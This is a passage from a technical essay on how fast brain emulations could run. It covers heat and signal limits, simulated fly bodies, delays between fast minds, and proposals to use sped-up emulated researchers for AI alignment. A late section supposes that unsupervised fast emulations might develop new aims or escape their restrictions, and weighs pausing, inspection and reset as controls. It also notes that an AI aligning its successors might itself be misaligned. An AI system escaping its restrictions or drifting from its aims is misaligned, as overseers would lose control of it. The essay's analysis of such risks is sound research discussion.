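| 0.0002 nJ | 100 kW | 14,000 | 80,000 | 1.4 m | 280 kW |

Because of the fourth root, the maximum speed isn't very sensitive to the energy and cooling figures, which are the least certain. Ten times better cooling, or circuits that use a tenth of the energy, would raise it by only 78%. A minimum delay ten times as long would raise it 5.6-fold.

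At 13 nanojoules per event, improving the cooling inside the cube eventually stops helping, because the water can't get in and out fast enough. If the water can carry away at most 25 megawatts of heat per square metre of one face, the maximum speed is about 2,000 times real time for a delay of 0.1 ms and 9,200 times for 1 ms.

Message handling time lowers the maximum speed-up much more. Adding 100 nanoseconds per message to the basic case, which has a delay of 0.1 ms, reduces the maximum from 900 to about 510. Adding one microsecond, as in current supercomputer networks, reduces it to about 95. At that speed the cube would be 11 metres wide and signals would cross it in 54 nanoseconds, so faster switches would help far more than better cooling.

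Laying the machine out like a brain would raise the limit. If axons conduct at 60 m/s, the machine's length multiplied by its speed factor could reach 500 km. At 13 nanojoules per event and 100 kilowatts per cubic metre, the maximum speed factor would be about 9,900, again ignoring handling time. The machine would be 50 metres wide and use 13 gigawatts, so the power supply would probably stop such a project before signal delay did.

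A speed factor of a million is much harder to reach, because even a machine with a brain-like layout could be at most half a metre wide. At the Graphcore processors' 13 nanojoules per event, it would give off about 200,000 times as much heat as water could carry out through one face under the same assumptions. If its circuits used as little energy per event as a brain does, about 65,000 times less than the Graphcore processors, it would still give off 20 megawatts, about three times what the water could carry. Faster flow, or pipes on several faces, might then make up the difference.

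## Experiments that connect a simulated brain to a body and a world

At a speed factor of 1,000, an emulated brain experiences more than 16 minutes in each real second. A webcam that takes 30 pictures a second would give it a new picture every 33 subjective seconds, and a sentence that takes a person three seconds to say would seem to last 50 minutes. A high-speed camera would send pictures more often, but successive pictures would look almost the same.

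Robot bodies are also too slow. To make a movement in a thousandth of the usual time, an arm must move 1,000 times as fast and accelerate a million times as hard. A hand that normally reaches for a cup at 1 metre per second would move at about three times the speed of sound. Hanson suggests in *The Age of Em* that fast ems would use small bodies, because small limbs can swing back and forth more often. If a limb's natural frequency is inversely proportional to its length, a body for speed factor 1,000 would be less than 2 mm tall.

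An emulation could slow down whenever it deals with the outside world, but even brief contact greatly reduces its average speed. If it spends 1% of its subjective time at real-time speed and the rest at speed factor 1,000, then out of 100 subjective hours, one takes a full hour and the other 99 take about six minutes in total, so the average speed factor is only 91. A simulated body in a simulated world avoids this slowdown if a computer can run both as fast as the brain.

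### How fast computers simulate bodies

All the simulated fly bodies described here run on MuJoCo, a physics engine (a program that calculates how objects move). In each time step, it works out where every body part is, finds the parts that touch, calculates the forces between them and moves everything forward in time. The next step starts from the result.

NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body based on X-ray scans, has 65 segments and 122 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Its software, FlyGym, became about ten times faster in March 2026. *Simulating embodied sensorimotor control with NeuroMechFly v2* reports that FlyGym runs at about twice real time on an ordinary processor and about 60 times real time on a GPU. The GPU figure is the combined speed of many flies simulated in parallel, each of which runs slower than that.

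The table lists the two kinds of speed separately. The GPU figures come from FlyGym's *GPU-accelerated simulation using MuJoCo Warp* and from *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that trains artificial neural networks to move simulated animals like real ones.

| Body and hardware | Physics step | Steps per second, one body | Speed factor, one body | Total for all copies |
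|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGym fly, ordinary processor | 0.1 ms | about 20,000 | about 2 | about 2 |
| FlyGym fly, GPU, 1,000 copies | 0.1 ms | 121 | 0.012 | 12 |
| MIMIC-MJX fly, GPU, 1 copy | 0.2 ms | about 1,200 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| MIMIC-MJX fly, GPU, 4,096 copies | 0.2 ms | about 150 | 0.029 | 119 |
| MIMIC-MJX rat, GPU, 1 copy | 2 ms | about 580 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| MIMIC-MJX rat, GPU, 4,096 copies | 2 ms | about 45 | 0.089 | 366 |

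The totals matter for training a controller, because thousands of copies can share the many hours of practice it takes. A single emulation instead needs one body simulated quickly, which GPUs do poorly. In figures that Zhang and colleagues compare, simulating 2 ms of physics for one fly took 8.3 ms on a recent GPU and 5.1 ms on one core of a 2014 processor. According to MuJoCo's documentation, its engineers designed the newest GPU version, Warp, to maximize the total number of steps per second, and the ordinary version to finish each step quickly. They are still working on Warp's handling of single connected bodies with more than about 60 degrees of freedom, which both fly models exceed.

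The rat simulation runs faster than the fly simulation, even though the computer completes fewer time steps per second, because each step covers ten times as much biological time. Small animals move quickly, so simulating them requires short steps. A simulated human body could probably use steps at least as long as the rat's, unless it included stiff or finely detailed parts.

### Flies with simulated bodies

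Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly that follows a taste towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Its brain is a network of about 140,000 point neurons, and its body is the NeuroMechFly model. The program calculates the brain's response to sensory input, moves the body for 15 ms and then repeats the cycle.

More than 1,000 neurons carry commands out of a fly's brain. Eon Systems picked a few by hand to control speed, turning, grooming and feeding, and left the leg movements to controllers trained to imitate real flies. The simulated eyes feed the brain model but have little effect on what the fly does, so the company calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative". Eon doesn't report how fast the simulation runs relative to real time, and it warns that a 15 ms interval may be too slow for some behaviours.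 A fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, or about three times in that interval.

In September 2026, programmers connected the wiring diagram of a male fly to video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported on versions for Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most don't contain a full loop from sensation to movement. One plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said that it was overtrained on a single track. It makes little use of what it sees and fails on other tracks. Other projects train a flexible controller on top of the wiring diagram, which Mineault thinks makes the diagram "beside the point".

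*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a simulated fly brain gets feedback from the physical world. A webcam supplies the fly's vision, its motor neurons drive the legs of a small walking machine, and the machine's motion sensors feed the fly's sense of balance. The program advances all 166,700 neurons by 20 ms at a time. It reports that each step takes about 85 ms on an ordinary processor, a speed factor of 0.23, and about 14 ms on a GPU, a speed factor of 1.46. The machine and the webcam can't speed up, so a faster brain would only wait for them. At a speed factor of 100, the webcam's pictures would arrive more than three subjective seconds apart.

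Sensory feedback can matter more than motor commands. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, a simulated network from a female fly exchanged signals with a NeuroMechFly body every 50 ms, and the simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. When the researchers replayed recorded leg commands with the fly's senses disconnected and its starting direction turned by 30 degrees, it reached 2%. An emulation's sensory input also depends on its own movements, so parallel-in-time methods can't have that input ready in advance.

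The experiment is weaker evidence that the brain's wiring steered the fly. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the loop, and the simulated fly reached 71% of the smell sources. A hand-written rule slowed the legs on the side with the stronger smell, and the network supplied one number, which measured how attractive the smell was. When that number was held fixed, a network with shuffled wiring navigated as well as the intact one. Without the rule, the intact network did no better than a random walk.

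Trained controllers can be even more misleading. Bingni Brunton and colleagues used one to steer a fly's body with a worm's wiring diagram, a combination they call a digital sphinx. In The Transmitter's *digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton warns that deep reinforcement learning can capture fly behaviour "really well" even when the model isn't biologically realistic. Such controllers also run quickly. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of a single fly, the controller took less than 1% of the computing time and the physics took nearly all the rest. A faithful emulation would have to replace the controller with a full nerve cord and muscles.

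### Games on an analogue chip

Researchers at Heidelberg have connected a simulated brain to a simulated world and run the two together about 1,000 times faster than real time, but the brain was tiny and the world very simple. In *Brain-Inspired Hardware for Artificial Intelligence*, a network on a BrainScaleS-2 prototype learned to play a version of the video game Pong. A small digital processor on the same chip simulated the ball and paddle, turned the ball's position into input spikes, and moved the paddle according to which neuron fired most.

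Running the game on the chip avoided a long delay. A 100-microsecond round trip to an outside computer would last 100 ms in the network's simulated time, about half a human reaction time. The small processor could keep up because a ball bouncing in a box takes only a few arithmetic operations per step, but it could not have simulated a body with a hundred joints fast enough.

### Ten microseconds for brain, body and world

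Suppose that an emulation runs at speed factor 100 and exchanges signals with its body every millisecond of biological time. That millisecond lasts 10 microseconds on an outside clock. If the brain, the body and the world take turns, then

brain time + body time + world time + message time ≤ 10 microseconds

For the whole loop to run at 100 times real time, each simulated millisecond must take 10 microseconds. If the brain gets half of that, it has 0.5 microseconds for each of its ten 0.1 ms steps, so it must run at 200 times real time during its turn.

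Existing systems are far from this target. The next table combines the record run of the cortical microcircuit on Graphcore processors, FlyGym's simulated body running on an ordinary processor, and the network delay of the LineShine supercomputer.

| Part of the loop | Time for 1 ms of biological time |
|---|---|
| Brain: 77,000 neurons, ten steps | 44 microseconds |
| Body: one fly, ten steps | 500 microseconds |
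| Messages: one hop each way | 2 microseconds |
| Total | 546 microseconds |

The loop would run at a speed factor of about 1.8, and the body would take more than 90% of the time. The loop combines a piece of mammalian cortex with an insect's body, so it gives only a rough estimate of each delay.

The brain and body simulations don't always have to take turns. A nerve signal takes about 20 ms to travel from a person's brain to the hand, which gives the simulations enough lookahead to run at the same time. Each then has the full 10 microseconds, and messages can travel during the calculation. But the body in the table would still limit the loop to about twice real time.

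### How realistic the body and world must be

Sandberg and Bostrom argue in their roadmap that a virtual world should be believable rather than physically accurate, since people overlook many errors in how objects behave. They think a fully convincing world matters mainly for an emulated person's long-term well-being. Hanson expects a comfortable virtual world to need far less computing than the emulated brain. Both views are plausible for an emulation that reads, writes or programs at a virtual desk. But a world that needs little hardware can still be slow if it depends on a long series of calculations that must be done one after another.

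Calculating contact between objects involves such a chain. Pressing harder at one point changes the load on all the others, so the engine estimates the contact forces and refines the estimates in several rounds, each based on the last. Zhang and colleagues used four to six rounds per step when training most of their animals. To save time, they calculated contact only between the animals' extremities and the ground, which rules out realistic grooming. Simulating an emulated person tying a shoelace would require calculating many more contacts.

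The bodies in these experiments also have no soft tissue. A simulation of skin or muscle divides it into small elements, which many processors can share. However, the simplest methods need time steps shorter than the time sound takes to cross one element. For elements 1 mm wide, that is about 0.7 microseconds, so at speed factor 100 each step must be computed within about 7 nanoseconds. Other methods allow longer steps but must solve a large set of equations each time.

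Vision is easier to divide among processors, because every point of a picture can be calculated separately. But the computer can't draw the next picture until the head's next position has been calculated, so the time for one picture still matters. With batch rendering on a GPU, FlyGym drew one picture for each of 100 flies in about 17 ms, an average of 0.17 ms per picture. A picture drawn alone would probably take longer than that.

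Some behaviours need a more accurate body than others. Muñoz Arias replaced the flies' muscles with springs, motors and other substitutes. A reflex that resists a push on the leg still worked in 39 of 40 tests, but walking speed ranged from about 5 to 14 mm per second. Crude muscles may therefore be enough for some reflexes but not for a natural walk.

The physics simulation also needed time steps of 0.01 ms. With 0.1 ms steps, the results hadn't converged, and a motor-driven fly drifted sideways only because of numerical error. If each 0.01 ms step took as long to compute as a step does in FlyGym on an ordinary processor, the simulated body would run at a fifth of real time. Muñoz Arias also recorded what a motionless fly would see and replayed it to the flies instead of simulating their vision live.

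### How far apart fast minds can talk

Two emulations at the same speed can talk to each other without waiting for slow human speech, but the signals between them still take time. The delay they experience is the real delay multiplied by their speed factor. Telephone engineers aim for a one-way delay of at most about 150 ms. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, the engineer Keith Henson allows a more generous two subjective seconds for the round trip. In optical fibre, these standards give the following maximum distances:

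| Speed factor | 150 ms one way | 2 seconds round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 km | 200,000 km |
| 1,000 | 30 km | 200 km |
| 1,000,000 | 30 m | 200 m |

Emulations running 1,000 times faster than real time could talk normally across a city. At a million times, they would have to share a building and use much faster network equipment. Even between neighbouring machines, one microsecond of message handling would feel like a second to them, which is longer than the telephone standard for delay allows.

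A signal between emulations on opposite sides of the Earth takes 0.2 seconds to travel through 20,000 km of fibre and back. That delay would feel like more than three minutes to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, and like 2.3 days at a million times. A reply from the Moon takes 2.6 seconds, which would feel like a month at a million times human speed. Henson gives two months, about twice the correct figure.

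Henson concludes that fast minds would gather in small communities. At a million times human speed, he imagines 28 million of them covering a sphere 300 metres across, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling. He gets 300 metres rather than 200 because he uses the speed of light in a vacuum. Each mind fits in a 10 cm cube and uses 20 kilowatts, which assumes hardware a thousand times more efficient than the brain. If the minds ran ten times faster, the sphere would be a tenth as wide and hold a hundredth as many.

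Contact with unaccelerated people would be slower still. An emulation running at 1,000 times real time would wait nearly six subjective weeks for a reply to an email that someone took an hour to answer. A commenter under Henson's article suggests managing a thousand outside projects at once. That would keep the emulation busy, but each project would still go only as fast as the people and laboratory experiments it depends on.

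## Scenario studies of fast emulated alignment researchers

An emulation that depends on other people or on laboratories has to wait for them. Several writers have suggested AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people want, as a field that needs less of this contact. If alignment researchers could think a hundred or a thousand times faster, they might do decades of work before anyone built an AI too powerful to control.

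### The proposal and the speeds it assumes

The motive for running emulated researchers fast is Yudkowsky's argument that adding more researchers can't make up for missing years of work. He assumed a millionfold speedup, but later versions of the proposal assume much less.

In her 2011 talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon assumed that emulations would run 100 to 1,000 times faster than real time. MIRI, the research institute where she worked, lists the talk as joint work with Carl Shulman (MIRI, 2014). Salamon compared the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, to the race for the atomic bomb, in which the United States was four years ahead. If the leader in an AI race developed emulation first and ran its researchers 1,000 times faster than real time, a four-year lead would allow 4,000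 years of safety work. She relied on Sandberg and Bostrom for the technical requirements, and their definition of emulation allows any speed.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, mentions "increased speeds" without giving a number. His paper is mostly about what people could do with emulations that they can copy, test and delete.

Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of people informally polled at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. Participants at a 2011 workshop were more cautious. The workshop's report, by Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI came before emulation, but the group's best guess was that nobody should accelerate emulation research, because doing so would probably bring superintelligence sooner.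 A commenter in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a discussion of the report, wrote that whoever dominated emulation could spend "thousands of subjective years" on the problem, compared with perhaps 50 to 80 years without emulation.

Faster AI progress revived interest in the idea. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting of about thirty researchers who considered whether a concerted effort could produce emulations in time to help. The report presents emulations as software that shares human values because it copies human brains. It gives no speed factor. It says the strategy works only if AGI isn't extremely close, money and effort can greatly speed up the development of emulations, and the effort doesn't create other serious risks. Foresight Institute held another workshop with 60 experts in May 2024.

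Critics writing online in 2026 assumed a speed factor of only about 5, based on existing graphics processors. At 20 bytes per synapse, 100 trillion synapses need 2 petabytes of memory, which takes 25,000 H100 processors. Each processor must update 3.4 million neurons, and a neuron with five compartments needs about 345 arithmetic operations per 0.1 ms step. Even if the processor runs at its full rate of 67 trillion operations a second, updating its neurons takes about 18 microseconds per step. That limits the speed factor to between 5 and 6, without counting any time for synapses or messages. At $2 per processor-hour, an emulation running five times faster than real time would cost $10,000 per subjective hour.

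### Subjective years and the electricity bill

The table shows how long a 40-year career would take at each speed factor and what its electricity would cost, assuming the Graphcore processors' 13 nanojoules per synaptic event and a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Speed factor | Calendar time for a 40-year career | Power | Electricity per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 years | 13 MW | $11 million |
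| 100 | 5 months | 130 MW | $110 million |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 1.3 GW | $1.1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 21 minutes | 1.3 TW | $1.1 trillion |

A subjective year costs about $1.1 million at any of these speeds, and a full career about $46 million. A government could easily afford that for a few exceptional people, if it could supply the power.

These figures leave out the hardware and the extra work of simulating plasticity. An emulated researcher with fixed synapses couldn't form lasting memories, so it would be of little use on problems that take longer than a conversation to solve.

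### Amdahl's law for research

Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program, also limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. If a share w of the work has to happen at ordinary speed and the researcher does the rest s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

gain = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

The ordinary-speed share includes training runs, laboratory experiments and replies from people who aren't emulations.

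| Share that must wait | Gain at speed factor 10 | At 100 | At 1,000 | At 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If 10% of the work is waiting that can't be sped up, no speed factor gives more than a tenfold gain, and a speed factor of 100 already gives most of it. Salamon's four-year lead would then be worth at most 40 years of ordinary research instead of 4,000. To get even half the benefit of a speed factor of 1,000, a researcher could wait only about nine hours for each year's worth of work, and only 32 seconds if the speed factor were a million.

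Much of today's alignment research is experimental. A training run that takes a week would last 19 subjective years for an emulation running at 1,000 times real time. Its operators could pause it during the run to save electricity, but the project would still take the extra week.

With years to prepare each experiment, researchers could also choose better ones, run several at once and get more out of the results. While waiting, they could work on theory, which needs little besides thought. The tenfold limit applies to a project whose share of waiting stays at 10%, so work on a mathematical theory of alignment could speed up far more than a programme of tests on large models.

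*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* discusses the same limit through a room in a Japanese cartoon where a year passes inside for every day outside, a speed factor of 365. The essay finds surprisingly few uses for the room, partly because of Amdahl's law and partly because of the heavy penalties for the person inside. It argues that most of those penalties wouldn't apply to emulations, or that their operators could reduce them. For example, an emulation doesn't age physically and can bring its colleagues along. It would still have to wait for any outside work that runs at normal speed.

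Salamon considers slow computers partly an advantage. She cites Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, as computers improve. Emulations would speed up along with the computers that run them, so computers would no longer seem to them to get faster. Emulated researchers could also keep better track of the AI programs they were testing. However, each test would take longer in subjective time.

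Speed also helps people trying to build more powerful AI. The commenter who mentioned thousands of subjective years pointed out that rival projects would gain the same time unless safety researchers controlled most of the emulations. Another commenter replied that the race would at least be fairer, and that a group that dominated emulation would have little reason to rush to build AGI.

Amdahl's law suggests that speeding up researchers would favour safety if a smaller share of alignment work than of AI development depends on steps that cannot be sped up, such as large training runs. If that share is 1% for alignment theory and 10% for AI development, a speed factor of 1,000 accelerates alignment theory 91-fold and AI development about tenfold. The advantage disappears if alignment turns out to need as many large training runs as AI development does.

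### One fast researcher or many copies

A thousand copies of an emulation running at normal speed use about as much electricity as one copy running 1,000 times faster. The copies could try a thousand approaches at once and check each other's proofs, and some could keep working while others waited for results. But if solving the problem takes a series of ideas that each depend on earlier ones, and one person would need 30 years to work through them, a thousand copies might not be able to finish in a year.

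Copies of one person also share that person's blind spots, and they can share what they learn only through speech or writing. An emulation running at normal speed would cost more than $1 million a year in electricity alone, which is more than most human researchers cost. Copies would be worth that price mainly if the original was unusually able or trustworthy.

Shulman notes that people work much better when rested and interested, so an operator could save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The method requires emulations that accept deletion, and it raises obvious moral objections. It also suits tasks that need little new learning, while the argument for speed is about long chains of thought.

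Nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sane, curious and loyal to its original aims for longer than 122 years, the longest documented human lifespan. An emulation with a speed factor of 1,000 would experience more subjective time than that in 45 days. Salamon's 4,000 subjective years would span more than 30 such lifetimes, so the work would probably have to pass from one emulation to another.

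Fresh copies from an early save would avoid the strain, but each would first have to learn what its predecessors had found. For example, a copy that worked for ten subjective years might spend the first two reading, and later copies would spend a larger share of their time catching up as results accumulated. A small team of different people running at 10 to 100 times real time looks more practical than either extreme. Its members could divide the work and argue with each other while still gaining decades of serial thought.

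### Whether emulation would arrive in time

The proposal helps only if emulation comes before the AI it is meant to make safe, or soon enough afterwards. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 scenarios in which emulation required affordable computing power, a way to scan a brain and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Of the scenarios in which emulation arrived at all, it arrived by 2064 in half and before 2040 in only 2.4%. Sandberg acknowledges that the result depends heavily on his guesses.

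In the model, the speed of the first emulations also depends on which requirement arrives last. In 56% of the scenarios it was computing power. A million dollars then bought at most one emulation at human speed, which left little computing power for a faster one. When neuroscience or scanning came last, computers had sometimes improved so much by then that the first emulations could run very fast, up to the limit set by the brain's sequential workings. A sudden scientific breakthrough is therefore more likely than steady progress in hardware to produce fast emulated researchers from the start.

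More recent estimates also point to a long wait. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests the late 2040s for a first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, if researchers first succeed with a much smaller brain. The uncertainty for humans is 20 to 50 years. By contrast, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years at the 2023 workshop. As of late 2026, nobody has even mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses.

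Advanced AI could shorten the wait for emulation, and Salamon mentions that a partly controlled AGI might develop it. But by Amdahl's law, the physical steps would limit this speedup too. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and technicians have to preserve, slice, stain and image the tissue. A careful team would also test the whole process on a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. Even with AI doing all the thinking, these steps would probably take a year or more.

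The strongest reply is that governments might pause AI development long enough for emulation to mature. Fast emulated researchers could then prepare for the end of the pause. But the proposal would depend on a political agreement that might by itself allow decades of ordinary research.

### Partial progress and AI capabilities

Another objection is that emulation research could make AI more dangerous well before it produces an emulation. Salamon notes that the three main inputs to this research (computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) would also help people build brain-like AI. In a 2017 comparison of routes to AGI, Daniel Eth cites Bostrom's argument that AI loosely based on the brain would be the least safe kind, because it would be messier than AI designed from scratch and, unlike an emulation, wouldn't copy any particular person's values.

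The benefits of emulation may come only at the end of its development. In an exchange quoted in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, Yudkowsky and Hanson agree that there is a sharp threshold in how well an emulation runs as the technology improves. A project below that threshold has no emulated researchers, but it may have learned how the cortex learns, which AI developers could use. Filling gaps in the brain data with machine learning would produce a working program sooner, but one less like the person being emulated.

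Supporters reply that some of the research carries little of this risk. A wiring diagram doesn't by itself reveal the brain's learning rules, and a map of the circuits behind human drives such as compassion might help alignment directly. Recent AI progress has also depended little on neuroscience. This weakens the objection, since a modest emulation project probably wouldn't speed AI up much, but it also makes AI more likely to arrive before emulation.

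### Overseeing people who think faster

If a supervisor goes home for eight hours, an emulation with a speed factor of 1,000 has 11 subjective months alone. A group of such emulations could develop new aims, or find a way out of its restrictions, before anyone checked on them. An emulation might also differ from the original person at the start. Drugs and lack of sleep change people's judgement through fairly small changes in brain chemistry, and errors in a model of plasticity could change an emulation's judgement too.

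The simplest safeguard is to pause the emulation for inspection. Suppose a human supervisor spends one hour checking its work after every subjective month. At a speed factor of 10, the checks barely reduce the effective speed, but at 100 they reduce it to 88, and at 1,000 to about 420. At a million, the emulation would finish each month in under three seconds and then wait an hour, so its effective speed would be about 730.

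Speed can also make testing easier. Before trusting an emulation, its operators could run a test copy through ten subjective years in under four days and see whether its values changed. Shulman suggests testing copies in staged situations, inspecting their software directly and returning them to a saved state before they drift. Rival governments could staff joint inspection teams with copies that each of them trusted. Salamon expects fast emulations to make later, less humanlike AI easier to monitor.

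Both writers see danger in these methods. Shulman warns that an army and a police force staffed by copies with identical loyalties could create a permanent totalitarian state, though they could also uphold a liberal constitution. Salamon compares a tightly controlled society of emulations to a panopticon, a prison where guards can watch every inmate, and says moral objections might prevent such a society.

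### AI systems that already do alignment research

As of late 2026, AI systems do some of the work these proposals reserved for emulated people. They write code for experiments, suggest ideas and help analyse results.

Some alignment tasks suit any fast researcher, whether an AI or an emulation. One is reducing a measurable failure in a small model, because small models train quickly and progress can be scored clearly. It is harder to judge how well AI would do on problems that need years of thought or have no agreed measure of success.

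AI also needs no brain scan, runs on existing computers and costs far less per hour of work than an emulation would. If a copy of a large AI model takes 8 to 16 processors, the 25,000 processors needed for one emulation could instead run about 1,600 to 3,100 copies. At the 2023 workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that emulation would be economically viable only if it cost no more than AGI. Foresight Institute reports that the participants disagreed about when AGI would arrive but tended to think it could be soon.

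The remaining argument for emulation is trust. An AI that helps align its successors might be misaligned itself, while a faithful emulation starts with a known person's values. That could justify spending a lot on a few emulated people to set goals and judge the AI's work, even if AI did nearly all the research. But people also deceive each other, and living experts could do much of this judging without the risks of emulation. The case for emulated judges is strongest if the AI works too fast for living people to follow.

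### How much speed the proposal needs

The speed factor required depends on the calendar time available. Fitting thirty years of thought into one year requires a speed factor of 30, into a month about 365, and into a day about 11,000.

Most of the proposal still works at a speed factor of 10. A four-year lead gives researchers 40 subjective years, equivalent to about 21 years of ordinary research if 10% of the work cannot be sped up. They can still run large experiments, and people can still supervise them. At speed factors of 100 to 1,000, work that is almost entirely theoretical gains much more. If 1% of the work cannot be sped up, the same lead is equivalent to 200 to 360 years of ordinary research, though checks by human supervisors would lower the upper figure.

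Only the most extreme scenarios need a speed factor of a million. One is a crisis that leaves a few hours to solve a problem that would otherwise take centuries. The emulated researchers would have to solve it almost entirely by thinking, because a single ten-minute experiment would last 19 subjective years.
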